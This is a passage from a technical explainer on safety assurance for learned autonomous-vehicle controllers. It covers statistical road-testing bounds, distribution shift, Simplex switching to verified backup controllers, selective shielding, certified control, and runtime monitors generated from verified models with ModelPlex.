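Changing the weights of the traffic network is a simple form of learned adversarial traffic. A more aggressive form trains the surrounding cars to cause crashes, usually by reinforcement learning. Such cars are good at finding failures, but estimating a failure rate also requires the probability of each of their manoeuvres in ordinary traffic. Dividing that probability by the adversary's probability of choosing the manoeuvre gives a ratio, and the product of these ratios over a run is the run's importance weight. If the adversary chooses a manoeuvre with probability 0.5 that ordinary drivers choose with probability 0.1, and does so ten times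 in a row, the weight is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. O'Kelly and colleagues kept their traffic close to the original drivers, partly to keep the importance weights manageable and partly to keep the behaviour human.

### Road mileage and prior evidence

Real roads supply the right distribution automatically, at least for the places where the car drives. For a test with no hazardous events, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the stopping rule in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component fault:

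distance = −ln(0.05) / accepted rate

This is the 3/n rule in miles. At the human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, it gives the 275 million miles quoted earlier. The rule applies only if the routes cover the relevant hazards, both known and unknown.

Requiring 275 million miles without a fatality would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Developers could allow for some fatalities in the test, but the cars would then have to drive further.

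Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the required mileage by using evidence from before the road test. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a full probability distribution over possible fatality rates, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, then uses the distribution consistent with them that gives the least support to the claim.

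Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked through an example in which an assessor wants 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers. Before counting any test miles, the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times as safe. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 90% probability that the car is exactly 100 times as safe and a 10% probability that its fatality rate is just above the human rate. The odds that the car is as safe as human drivers therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each fatality-free mile raises the odds slightly, and it takes 69 million miles to reach 19 to 1. An assessor who is only 10% sure at the start begins with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, more than the ordinary calculation requires.

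Most of the confidence here comes from the prior belief, since the 69 million miles only slightly more than double the odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting that belief with simulation results and verification of the car's simpler safety subsystems, so a proof about a safety controller could shorten the road test. But the 90% is still a judgement about how often such evidence turns out to be right, and no amount of failure-free driving could justify a claim stronger than the assessor's original target of 100 times as safe.

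To support a claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, the conservative calculation needs 3.88 billion miles, even with the 90% belief. A Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand needs 1.15 billion. The conservative calculation needs more because, in its worst case, a fatality is almost impossible with a good car, so a single fatality is strong evidence that the car is bad.

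The assessor's confidence also depends on how much detail the failure records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. If the log records only that one failure occurred, the assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further failure-free decisions, but an assessor with the same beliefs may never regain it if the log also records which kind of failure occurred.

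More information lowers confidence here because the assessor has assumed only a minimum rate for all failures combined, so a good monitor might never miss a hazard and fail only by intervening needlessly. In that case, a single missed hazard would show that the monitor is not a good one, but the assessor can't see this in a log that doesn't record the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that confidence can recover if there is separate evidence for a minimum rate of each kind of failure. If no failures occur, it makes no difference whether the log records their kind.

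Such logs are also hard to label. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the recording doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the label depends on their simulation.

### When the distribution changes

All of these bounds apply only to situations drawn from the sampled distribution, and a car that moves to a new city will meet different junctions, weather and driving habits. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more fatality-free miles the car would then need, after completing the 69 million required in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs none. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The same figures apply to a new software version, given the same certainty that it is no worse than the old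 one.

Waymo's total of more than 200 million driverless miles therefore isn't directly comparable with the 69 or 275 million miles above. The comparison would require a record without fatalities and an argument that miles from different cities and software versions can be combined to support one claim.

Other drivers change the distribution by reacting to the car. If a new version of the controller makes the rear car in the running example keep a longer gap, more drivers will cut in than in recordings of the old version. Simulated drivers can react, but someone has to model their reactions. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on recordings of human traffic and acknowledge that such data don't show how people behave around autonomous cars.

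One way to handle a change in the distribution of encounters is to assume a limit on its size. If replacing at most 1% of the old encounters would produce the new distribution, the failure probability can rise by at most one percentage point, even if every replacement ends in a crash. A bound of 0.3% therefore becomes 1.3%. The same allowance works for conformal prediction. To keep a 99% target under a change of 0.5%, the engineer calibrates for 99.5% and, with 999 runs, takes the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th. The method can't support a claimed failure probability of one in ten million unless the change is smaller than one in ten million, which is too small for anyone to measure.

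Another way to allow for changed driving conditions is to assume a limit on how much more common any situation can become. If no situation becomes more than four times as common, the failure probability can at most quadruple, so supporting the original bound takes four times as many failure-free runs. This assumption suits a move from a dry region to one with four times as much rain, but not a move to a region with snow if the original distribution had none.

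Engineers can also bound the failure probability separately for each condition. If it is below 0.3% in each of ten kinds of weather, it is below 0.3% for any mixture of them, so the bound still holds if it rains more or less often. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds together, they need 99.5% confidence in each, which takes about 1,760 runs without a failure per condition. The total is about 17,600 runs instead of 1,000, and the bounds still depend on the runs within each condition being representative.

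Gathering fresh data in the new setting relies least on assumptions, but it exposes people to the risk during data collection. Salako and Muhammad describe a staged approach that limits this exposure. The developer permits a small amount of driving at first and expands it as failure-free operation supports predictions about the next stage. This slows the rollout, and a major software change may force the developer to go back a stage.

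### Dividing the work with a proof

If its assumptions hold, a proof is valid regardless of how often each situation occurs, while a statistical bound can cover components that nobody can model. One way to combine them is to use conformal prediction to set the error bound in a perception contract, then compute the reachable set under all errors within that bound. If the error stays within the bound throughout 95% of runs, the vehicle stays within the reachable set throughout at least 95% of runs.

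The error bound has to hold for the whole run. If an engineer bounds the error separately at each of 90 steps and wants all the bounds to hold with 95% probability, each one must hold with 99.94% probability. This requires at least 1,799 calibration runs, and the resulting bounds tend to be loose. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) tightens the bounds by dividing the vehicle's possible states into regions. Perception often errs more in some states than in others, so each region gets its own bound, and a search procedure chooses the boundaries between regions.

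They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. One neural network estimated the car's position from deliberately blurred images, and a second chose the thrust. With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an existing method that varies the bound over time. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, because a reachable set that straddles two regions has to continue as two separate cases. With two or three regions, the sets were larger than those of the existing method. The calibration images had the same kind of blur as the test images, so the 95% guarantee does not cover other kinds of degradation.

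Engineers can also divide the situations, proving some safe and sampling only the rest. Suppose a proof covers the starting states of 99% of the two cars' encounters, and the engineer draws random runs only from the other 1%. If 1,000 of these runs are clean, the failure probability within that 1% is below 0.3%, so the overall probability is below 0.003%. Reaching the same figure by sampling all encounters would take 100,000 clean runs. Bounding the overall probability at one in ten million would take 300,000 clean runs instead of 30 million.

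The proof also finds failures that sampling would probably miss. A later section describes a highway network that passed 1,000 simulated runs and still had counterexamples. Sampling can cover the states where the verifier ran out of time. It can also cover encounters that break one of the proof's assumptions, such as a lead car that brakes harder than 8 m/s².

The 1% share is itself a statistical estimate, and it can change. If a cold winter makes the unproven encounters ten times as common, the bound rises from one in ten million to one in a million, even if the car is no more likely to fail in any one of them. Once the car is in service, the developer therefore has to keep measuring how often it enters the unproven region.

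## Building the runtime system around a verified component

A car must stay safe even when it enters a state that no proof covers. The Simplex architecture handles this by switching to a backup controller. Nesti and colleagues explain that engineers originally devised it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. A learned controller poses a similar problem, because it may drive well even though nobody can guarantee that it is safe in every state.

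In the two-car example, the network drives the follower, and the backup is a fixed routine that brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. The designers have to work out when the backup must take over and when it may hand control back.

### Recoverable states and the switching test

A state is recoverable if the backup can take over and keep the vehicle safe from then on. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines a recoverable region as one that contains no unsafe state and that the vehicle never leaves while the backup drives. This makes the region an invariant of the vehicle under the backup. For the two cars, the following-distance condition describes the region, so at 25 m/s the recoverable states are those with more than 28.4 m between the cars' midpoints.

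The switch should check that the state will remain recoverable throughout the next control period, because the next command stays in force for that whole period. At 31.5 m, for example, the current state is recoverable and the follower can safely coast for 0.1 s, but if it accelerates at 2 m/s², the backup may take over too late. The switch should therefore allow coasting and reject that acceleration.

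Phan and colleagues list three ways to build such a test. Designers can shrink the recoverable region by the largest change in state that any command could cause in one period, and switch whenever the vehicle leaves the smaller region. They can simulate one period, which works if the model has only one possible outcome. They can also compute the reachable set for one period and check that all of it is recoverable. A single simulation is not enough for the two cars, because the leader may do anything from accelerating to braking hard.

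### Why the main controller doesn't matter to the guarantee

Suppose the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. If the main controller's command passes the test, the vehicle is still in a recoverable state one period later. If the command fails, the backup drives for that period and, by definition, keeps the vehicle in the recoverable region. The same reasoning applies to every later period, so the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state.

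This argument applies to any main controller, whether it is a large neural network or a random number generator. The controller's quality affects only how often the backup has to drive. The argument does require a correct backup proof, a vehicle model that covers what really happens during one period, and a test that finishes on time. The main controller must also be unable to interfere with the test or bypass it, for instance by using up the computer's processing time or sending commands straight to the brakes.

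### Allowing for computing time

The test has to cover the whole time from the measurement until the next command can take effect. If the calculation takes 0.05 s after the sensors measure the gap, and the resulting command stays in force for 0.1 s, the car may travel for 0.15 s before anything can correct it. If it coasts for that whole time, the required distance at 25 m/s is 32.2 m, compared with 30.9 m if the test covers only the 0.1 s command.

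Designers therefore need to know the longest time the calculation can take, which is much harder to establish than the average. If the calculation overruns and the old command stays active, each extra period of coasting uses another 2.5 m. A simple remedy is a timer that starts the backup whenever no answer arrives by the deadline. If the timer is reliable, a slow calculation then causes needless braking instead of late braking.

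The time limit can also determine which method is practical. The two-car test is a short formula, but a car that steers around obstacles may need a full reachability calculation at every step.

### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, a person had to re-enable the main controller after the backup took over, which is impractical for a car that could otherwise continue its journey. But if the switch returns control as soon as the test allows, the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

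Suppose the two cars are both travelling at 25 m/s, 31.5 m apart, the leader keeps a steady speed, and the network always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The backup brakes for a tenth of a second, which slows the follower enough to pass the test. The follower then accelerates for two or three tenths of a second, fails the test and brakes again. The follower never leaves the recoverable region, but its passengers would feel several jolts every second, and the driver behind would see the brake lights flicker.

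Designers can prevent this by making the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for leaving it in control. Phan and colleagues do so for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 m, and control returns only when the obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. They also suggest simulating the network for several periods and returning control only if it wouldn't trigger the switch in that time. Neither choice affects safety, because every command from the network still has to pass the test.

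However, a long wait before returning to the main controller can slow the vehicle. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) tested a learned path-following controller on a Husky robot and required the backup to keep control for at least 12.45 s after taking over, which lowered the robot's average speed. The paper suggests limiting the average rate of switching instead, but this would require stricter monitoring of each return to the main controller.

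### A verified network as main controller, backup or filter

A network can occupy any position in this arrangement, and what engineers have to prove depends on the position.

| Position | What to prove | Consequence if the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | From every recoverable state, the network's command leads to another recoverable state | The backup may have to step in, but the vehicle stays safe |
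| Backup | From every recoverable state, the vehicle stays safe for as long as the network drives | The region isn't known to be recoverable, so the whole guarantee is lost |
| Filter | From every recoverable state, and for every command that the main controller could propose, the network's output leads to another recoverable state | An unsafe command may reach the brakes |

The backup is usually the hardest component to verify, because its proof has to cover everything that happens after it takes over. A backup that always stops the car is easier, because the proof can end at standstill, provided a stationary car counts as safe. Stopping from 25 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 5 s. If the backup keeps any memory between periods, the proof and the switching test must include that memory in the state. The switching test of Maderbacher and colleagues includes it.

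### Reachability calculations on board

*On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, tested switching between a learned controller and a backup on the F1/10 race car from the hallway study. A reachability calculation ran on the car 20 times a second. It assumes that the current command stays in force for the next second and computes a set that encloses everywhere the car could go. If this set touches a wall or an obstacle, the backup takes over and steers towards gaps between obstacles. The learned controller regains control only after its commands have passed the check for 25 periods in a row, or 1.25 s.

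Each calculation has a time limit of 25 ms. The program first computes a rough enclosure in large time steps, then halves the step and repeats while time remains. Even the rough enclosure contains every position the model can reach, so running out of time tends to cause a needless intervention rather than a missed one.

The program ran on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a task will finish. On the car's own computer with the 25 ms budget, the program missed at most 0.07% of its deadlines on average in every set-up, or about one every 70 s at 20 calculations a second. The researchers could report only the longest times they observed, not a proven maximum. They also ran the driving networks on a separate computer, because the camera network needed too much of the on-board computer's capacity, so these timings don't show what happens when the program and the networks compete for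 the same processor.

The car crashed in 93 (6.5%) of 1,440 simulated runs with six traffic cones on the track. More than half of the crashes happened at 1.5 m/s, the highest speed tested, with controllers trained to imitate another driver. The researchers eliminated those crashes by extending the lookahead beyond one second, which suggests that the switch had acted too late.

The real car had no collisions in 80 runs on a track without obstacles. However, the learned controllers drove only 9 to 26% of the time, depending on the set-up, because most of the track was less than a metre wide and the check kept predicting contact with the walls. The lack of collisions is therefore mainly evidence about the backup.

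Musau and colleagues did not verify that backup, and they acknowledge that the car could enter a state from which every path leads to a collision. A path that is clear for one second may still end in such a state. This matters less for the small car, which can stop from 1.5 m/s within about a second. The car in the two-car example needs 5 s to stop from 25 m/s, so a one-second check would be nearly useless for it.

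Assuming a constant command also causes needless interventions, because a car heading for the outside of a bend will normally steer away. In *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption by including the network in the calculation, so the reachable set reflects the commands the network would give later. They tested the method on a simulated Turtlebot, a small indoor robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s, running the check every 0.2 s. Looking 30 steps ahead instead of 10 made the robot react to obstacles earlier, but it took more computing time and raised the backup's share of the driving from 27% to 32%. The method needs a network small enough to analyse on board, and the researchers assumed that their backup was safe.

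Another way to avoid needless interventions is to relax the test. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) combines a theorem prover with reachability analysis to check short-term and long-term safety at the same time, and allows temporary violations of the long-term condition. This is reasonable only if the long-term condition is stricter than necessary. In the two-car example, a follower closer than the following-distance condition allows may already be unable to avoid a crash.

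Studies of ordinary traffic have relied mainly on simulation. *Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* pairs a learned lane-changing controller with one that is safe by design, and proves that the switching logic avoids collisions. In its highway simulations, traffic moved efficiently at different densities. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar framework, Simplex-Drive, for vehicles with machine-learning controllers.

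### Extending the recoverable region during operation

Reachability tools overestimate where the backup controller might take the vehicle, so they may fail to prove that a recoverable state is recoverable. Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small proven region and extend it where the main controller drives. When a command would take the vehicle outside the region, the tool computes where the backup would go from there. If every path returns to the region or settles into a new safe set, the tool adds the new states to the region. The switch then allows similar commands from the main controller.

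If the backup isn't safe when started from the new states, the tool searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the region and adds it to the backup as a patch. Neither adding states nor patching the backup weakens the guarantee, because the added states have their own proof and the old proof stays valid.

The method was tested on a modelled race car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The backup controller steers to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops. The main controller was a conventional path follower, not a neural network, although the method would treat both the same way. The first lap needed many extensions, and later laps settled at about 40 each.

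On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute. A plain switching test took about 10 ms, and a test with an extension took less than a second. A car at 25 m/s covers up to 25 m during a test with an extension, so it would have to let the backup drive first and use the larger region on a later occasion. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest this for vehicles with too little computing power. Patching took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so they recommend doing it in simulation before deployment.

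The tool enlarges each state it checks in all directions so that it doesn't need a new proof for every slightly different state. In one test over 7.5 laps, it needed 803 extensions with the largest enlargement and 2,945 with the smallest. But larger sets are harder to prove safe, and the backup stepped in 268 times with the largest enlargement and 123 times with the smallest.

The model allows the car to change speed instantly, so the backup can stop it without any braking distance. The track also has no other cars. The results show that a region can grow safely during operation, but a road car would need a model with braking and traffic, and both would make each extension harder to compute.

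### Retraining behind the switch

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture improves the main controller instead of the region. While the backup controller drives, the network keeps outputting commands that the vehicle doesn't carry out. A training program simulates one step of each command, penalises those that would have failed the switching test and rewards good driving. The updated network regains control once the conditions for switching back hold.

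The researchers ran the simulated rover from 10,000 starting points in a field of 12 fixed obstacles. The backup took over in 456 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. They then tested the network without a backup on 1,000 starting points. It would have triggered the switch in 8 runs, down from 100 before the updates, and it reached its target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, because they didn't concentrate on the situations where the network had failed.

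A separate experiment on a simulated pendulum compared two ways of handling unsafe commands during training. When the training program replaced each unsafe command with the backup's command and trained on that, the networks issued unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs. They issued none when the program penalised the unsafe command itself. A network trained behind a filter may therefore never learn to avoid the commands the filter blocks, so engineers should test it with the filter off before concluding that it drives safely.

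Retraining on the road invalidates any proof about the network, so a developer who relies on such a proof would have to repeat it before using the new version. The Simplex guarantee still holds because it applies to any main controller.

### Shielding only where the proof is missing

If engineers can prove a network safe in part of its input range, the vehicle's shield only has to check commands outside that part. This is called selective or verification-guided shielding. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies it to robots controlled by foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data such as text and images.

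These networks are far too large to verify, so the researchers split the controller in two. The large network takes the camera image and a plain-language instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons takes those numbers, together with readings from safety sensors such as a LiDAR scanner, and chooses the action. The verification covers every possible list of numbers, so a certified region remains valid even if the large network outputs the wrong numbers for a scene.

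Before deployment, the verifier divides the small network's input range into boxes and certifies those where it finds the network safe. During operation, the robot carries out the chosen action directly if the current input lies in a certified box. Otherwise, the shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The table shows the simulation results.

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Steps with an override | Success without shield | Success with shield |
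|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom large network | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf large network | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

No shielded run violated a safety rule, while up to 2.7% of unshielded runs did. The certified share did not predict the number of overrides well, because a robot may spend much of its time in a small uncertified region. Even infrequent overrides can have a large effect on performance. With the off-the-shelf network, the shield changed about one action in 90, yet the success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

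On a real indoor robot, the verifier certified 77.1% of the inputs, and the shield was active in 7.8% of steps. The robot collided in none of the 18 runs with the shield and in 27.8% of runs without it. By the method for counting failures, 18 runs without a collision support only the claim that the collision probability is below about 15%.

The certificates are also weaker than ordinary proofs because the verifier only samples points. With the settings used in simulation, it establishes with 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified inputs are unsafe. For the real robot, the confidence was 97.6%. The 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, not of driving time, so the robot might encounter the unsafe inputs often. The shield would not intervene, because it is switched off for certified inputs.

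The properties also concern single actions, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close. This suits the simulated indoor robot, which moves about 6 cm per step. A property for a car at 25 m/s would have to account for the car's stopping distance.

Selective shielding is most useful when checking an action is slow. For the two cars, the check is one short formula, so the follower may as well run it every time and catch any errors in the certificate.

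### When the checker is itself a neural network

A full reachability calculation may be too slow to run on board. One possible remedy is to train a neural network on many precomputed reachable sets so that it can predict new ones quickly. A conventional tool overestimates the reachable set, so its errors cause needless interventions, but a network can also underestimate the set. The switch may then allow a command that leads to an unrecoverable state, and the argument for the Simplex guarantee no longer works.

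Engineers can enlarge the predicted sets by a margin found with conformal prediction, but this makes the guarantee statistical. As with perception errors, the margin has to hold for a whole drive, not just a single check. Retraining the main controller can also undermine the guarantee, because it changes the states the checker receives.

It is safer to use the network only where its mistakes cannot allow a dangerous command. For example, it could predict that the backup will soon have to take over, so that the car slows down gently in advance, while a conventional test still decides which commands to allow. It could also propose a safe set that a simpler program then proves to be invariant, since checking a set is often much easier than finding one.

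### Requiring the controller to supply evidence

Jackson and colleagues apply the same distinction between finding and checking to perception. They argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. In their view, a conventional monitor can't meet all three requirements in a car. It needs complicated perception software to tell a snowflake from an obstacle, which makes it too complex to verify, while a simple monitor either brakes for snow or fails to detect a motorcycle.

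Their alternative, certified control, requires the main controller to submit evidence with each proposed action. To continue ahead, the controller selects LiDAR points that show a clear path and leaves out those it classifies as snow. The scanner digitally signs its readings so the controller can't fabricate them. The monitor then checks that every selected point is at least the stopping distance away and that the points cover the lane without large gaps. The controller can't hide an obstacle larger than the permitted gaps by leaving out its points, because the resulting hole would fail the check.

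The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale race car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted the evidence when only confetti was in the way. When the researchers altered the controller so that it misclassified the cables as snow, the monitor rejected its evidence. They verified the monitor's 32 lines of code by hand, while the controller software that produced the evidence had 2,162 lines.

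The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed both a minimum width and a minimum height, so the monitor could miss a tall, thin pole. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It also depends on accurate scanner data, and a reflective wall that looks like open space could produce convincing but false evidence.

In the two-car example, a follower with evidence only of the leader's distance would have to treat the leader as stationary and stay 67.5 m behind it instead of 28.4 m. To follow more closely, it would also need evidence of the leader's speed. A network that turns images directly into steering commands doesn't produce evidence, so developers would have to build a separate component to select the evidence.

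### Backups that are unsafe in traffic

A backup that halts the vehicle suits a small robot, but a car that stops in a live motorway lane becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 25 m/s who reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 100 m to stop. The two-car property would still hold if the car stopped there, because it only requires that the follower not touch the leader.

Needless interventions are dangerous as well as annoying. Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on an empty motorway "clearly unacceptable". They also object to handing control to a human driver, whose attention tends to lapse while the car drives itself. Certified control has a particular weakness here because a software fault that stops the controller from assembling its evidence triggers an intervention even when the road is clear.

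Gentler braking gives the drivers behind more time, but the backup then has to take over earlier. If it brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, the smallest recoverable distance at 25 m/s rises from 28.4 m to 44.1 m. Other drivers are also more likely to cut in when the distance is longer, which would trigger more interventions. A reasonable compromise is to brake gently when the distance first becomes short, brake harder only when necessary, and base the proof on the hard braking.

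The backup could also pull over to the hard shoulder, but it would then have to perceive the neighbouring lanes and predict how the cars in them will move. This would make the proof much harder and make the backup depend on the same perception software that may have caused the problem. The backup would also still need a safe way to stop if the shoulder is blocked.

Better communication between the safety layer and the planner could make some stops unnecessary. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer sends verified obstacle positions to the planner, which can then look for a way around a parked car it had missed. The researchers tested the safety layer in simulated scenes with a parked obstacle, clear weather and no traffic, and tested the replanning in a separate simulator. The parked-obstacle tests therefore don't show how safe it is to stop or swerve among moving cars.

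### Verifying the network, the checker or both

Researchers disagree about where to focus verification. One option is to verify the network and omit the switch, which avoids needless interventions, rapid switching and the danger of an abrupt stop. Corsi and colleagues take a more moderate position, with verification as the main goal and a shield as a fallback, because they object that a shield can be slow and that its replacement action may be bad for the task. But the proof has to be repeated whenever the network changes, and it is not feasible for the largest driving networks.

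The alternative is to verify only the switch and the backup, or a small evidence checker, so that developers can replace the main controller freely. Jackson and colleagues favour this approach because they doubt anyone can verify a car's machine-learning software at any cost. However, if the main controller is poor, the backup does most of the driving, as happened on the real F1/10 track, and the backup may be unsuitable for continuous driving.

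Verifying the network as well as the checker and backup controller takes more work, but a proof about the network reduces the number of interventions. The switch to the backup covers states outside that proof, such as those that follow when another car cuts in, and catches some errors in the verifier or the network's software. For a small network that reads the gap and two speeds, the extra work is small, and doing both is clearly the better choice. For a large camera network, verifying the checker and backup is currently the only practical option.

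Using both does not help much if the two proofs share a false assumption. On ice, for example, the network's proof and the switching test may both assume harder braking than the tyres can deliver. The switch can't detect this by checking the distance, because its calculation uses the wrong braking rate, so the car needs a separate monitor for the braking assumption.

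## Deriving monitors from the assumptions of a proof

A monitor for the braking assumption has to react to slippery roads, and one for the sensor assumption has to react to wrong distance measurements. Developers often install a more general anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when the sensor data look unlike the training data. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that such alarms often have no direct connection to a verified guarantee. For example, if a camera records an unusual image of a stop sign, it isn't clear how far this weakens a proof that the car won't collide.

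In the two-car example, an anomaly detector can both raise false alarms and miss violated assumptions. If the lead vehicle is a carnival float, the detector may raise an alarm even though the follower measures the gap correctly and every assumption holds. On a clear day with ice on the road, the images may look ordinary, so the detector raises no alarm even though the follower's guaranteed braking has dropped from 5 to 3 m/s². A monitor derived from the proof avoids both errors by checking the proof's assumptions directly.

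### Turning a verified model into a formula

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generates such monitors from a model already verified in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof shows that every run of the model is safe, so it covers the real system if the system's behaviour matches one of those runs. At each step, the monitor therefore checks whether the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the current one. ModelPlex turns this check into a formula that contains only the values before and after the step.

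Their example is a water tank with a single state variable, the water level x, which must not exceed a maximum m. A controller sets the flow f into the tank (negative for draining) and sets it again after at most ε seconds. The verified model allows any flow from −1 litre per second up to (m − x)/ε. At that upper limit, the tank would be exactly full after ε seconds, so it can't overflow before the next decision. If x⁺ is the level after the step and t is the time that has passed, the step fits the model when all of these conditions hold:

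−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

0 ≤ t ≤ ε

x⁺ = x + ft, with x and x⁺ both at least 0

Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, ε is 1 s and the level is 9.5 litres. The largest permitted inflow is then 0.5 litres per second. If the controller proposes 0.8, the first condition fails before the valve moves, and a backup can replace the command. If the controller proposes 0.4, the level should be 9.9 litres a second later. A reading of 9.7 violates the last condition. The tank is further from overflowing than expected, but it may have a leak or a sticking valve, and the proof doesn't cover either fault.

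Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* calls these two monitors a controller monitor and a model monitor. A controller monitor checks only the command, so it can block a bad one before it has any effect. A model monitor checks the whole step, including how the physical system responded, so it can detect departures from the model only after they happen.

For the two cars, the controller monitor is the switching test described earlier. The model monitor checks that the follower's speed changed as commanded, that the leader braked no harder than 8 m/s², that the gap changed in line with both speeds, and that the next command arrived on time. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², its speed falls by 1.0 m/s in a tenth of a second, more than the 0.8 m/s the model allows.

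Sensor errors make this check difficult. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s, the difference between two readings may be wrong by up to 1 m/s. For readings a tenth of a second apart, the resulting error in the leader's deceleration may be as large as 10 m/s², which is more than the limit being checked. Comparing readings a second apart reduces the maximum error to 1 m/s² but delays the alarm.

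Real equipment would also constantly violate an exact equation such as x⁺ = x + ft. Including the expected error in the model and repeating the proof fixes this. If the tank's actual flow may differ from the commanded flow by 0.1 litres per second, the monitor can accept any level from 9.8 to 10.0 litres after a commanded inflow of 0.4, but the controller's largest permitted inflow drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A larger tolerance reduces needless alarms but restricts the controller more.

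Engineers could write the tank's formula by hand, but with a larger model they might easily leave out a condition. ModelPlex generates the formula inside the theorem prover, together with a proof that any step satisfying it fits the model. An earlier version produced long, repetitive formulas that a separate, unverified program shortened, so the researchers had to verify the result again. The 2016 version both generates and shortens the formulas inside the prover.

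The monitor checks only measured states, so it can't detect a departure from the model that begins and ends between two measurements. An alarm also doesn't guarantee that the backup will succeed. Mitsch and Platzer prove the backup safe only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model, and otherwise it is a best effort.

This matters most for the follower's brakes. A model monitor can detect that they are weaker than assumed only when the car brakes, which may be too late to avoid a collision. The car needs an earlier estimate of tyre grip, even an uncertain one.

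### Checking a real driving platform

Most vehicle studies with ModelPlex have used simple simulated controllers. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, October 2026) applies the same approach to Autoware, an open-source driving platform used in research and on real vehicles.

The study covers the part of Autoware that follows a planned path. The path is a series of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed. The controller contains no neural network. It uses a geometric rule to steer along an arc towards a waypoint ahead and a separate feedback rule to correct the speed.

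Autoware's own calculations are too complicated for KeYmaera X to handle easily, so Ishii used a simpler model adapted from earlier work on ground robots. In this model, the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that meet certain conditions. Ishii proved two properties:

- The vehicle always stays within a narrow band around an arc to the waypoint. Whenever it is within the position tolerance of the waypoint, its speed is within the speed tolerance.
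- If the vehicle is moving and the waypoint lies ahead, some sequence of accelerations will bring it there at an acceptable speed.

Ishii calls the first property safety, but the model contains no other road users, so the proof doesn't rule out collisions.

The proofs apply to Autoware only when its behaviour meets the model's conditions. The starting condition, *Init*, requires the vehicle to be inside the band with enough distance left to reach the target speed. *Feas* requires the chosen curvature to keep the waypoint inside the band at every step. *Go* limits the acceleration to 1.5 m/s² in either direction and requires each command to leave enough distance to reach the target speed.

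Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, using a simple simulator and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. A program divided the recordings into overlapping windows, each ending when the car reached or passed its first waypoint. The table shows the results for tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s.

| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition failed | 9.4% | 11.2% |
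| All conditions held, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A later condition failed, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A later condition failed, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

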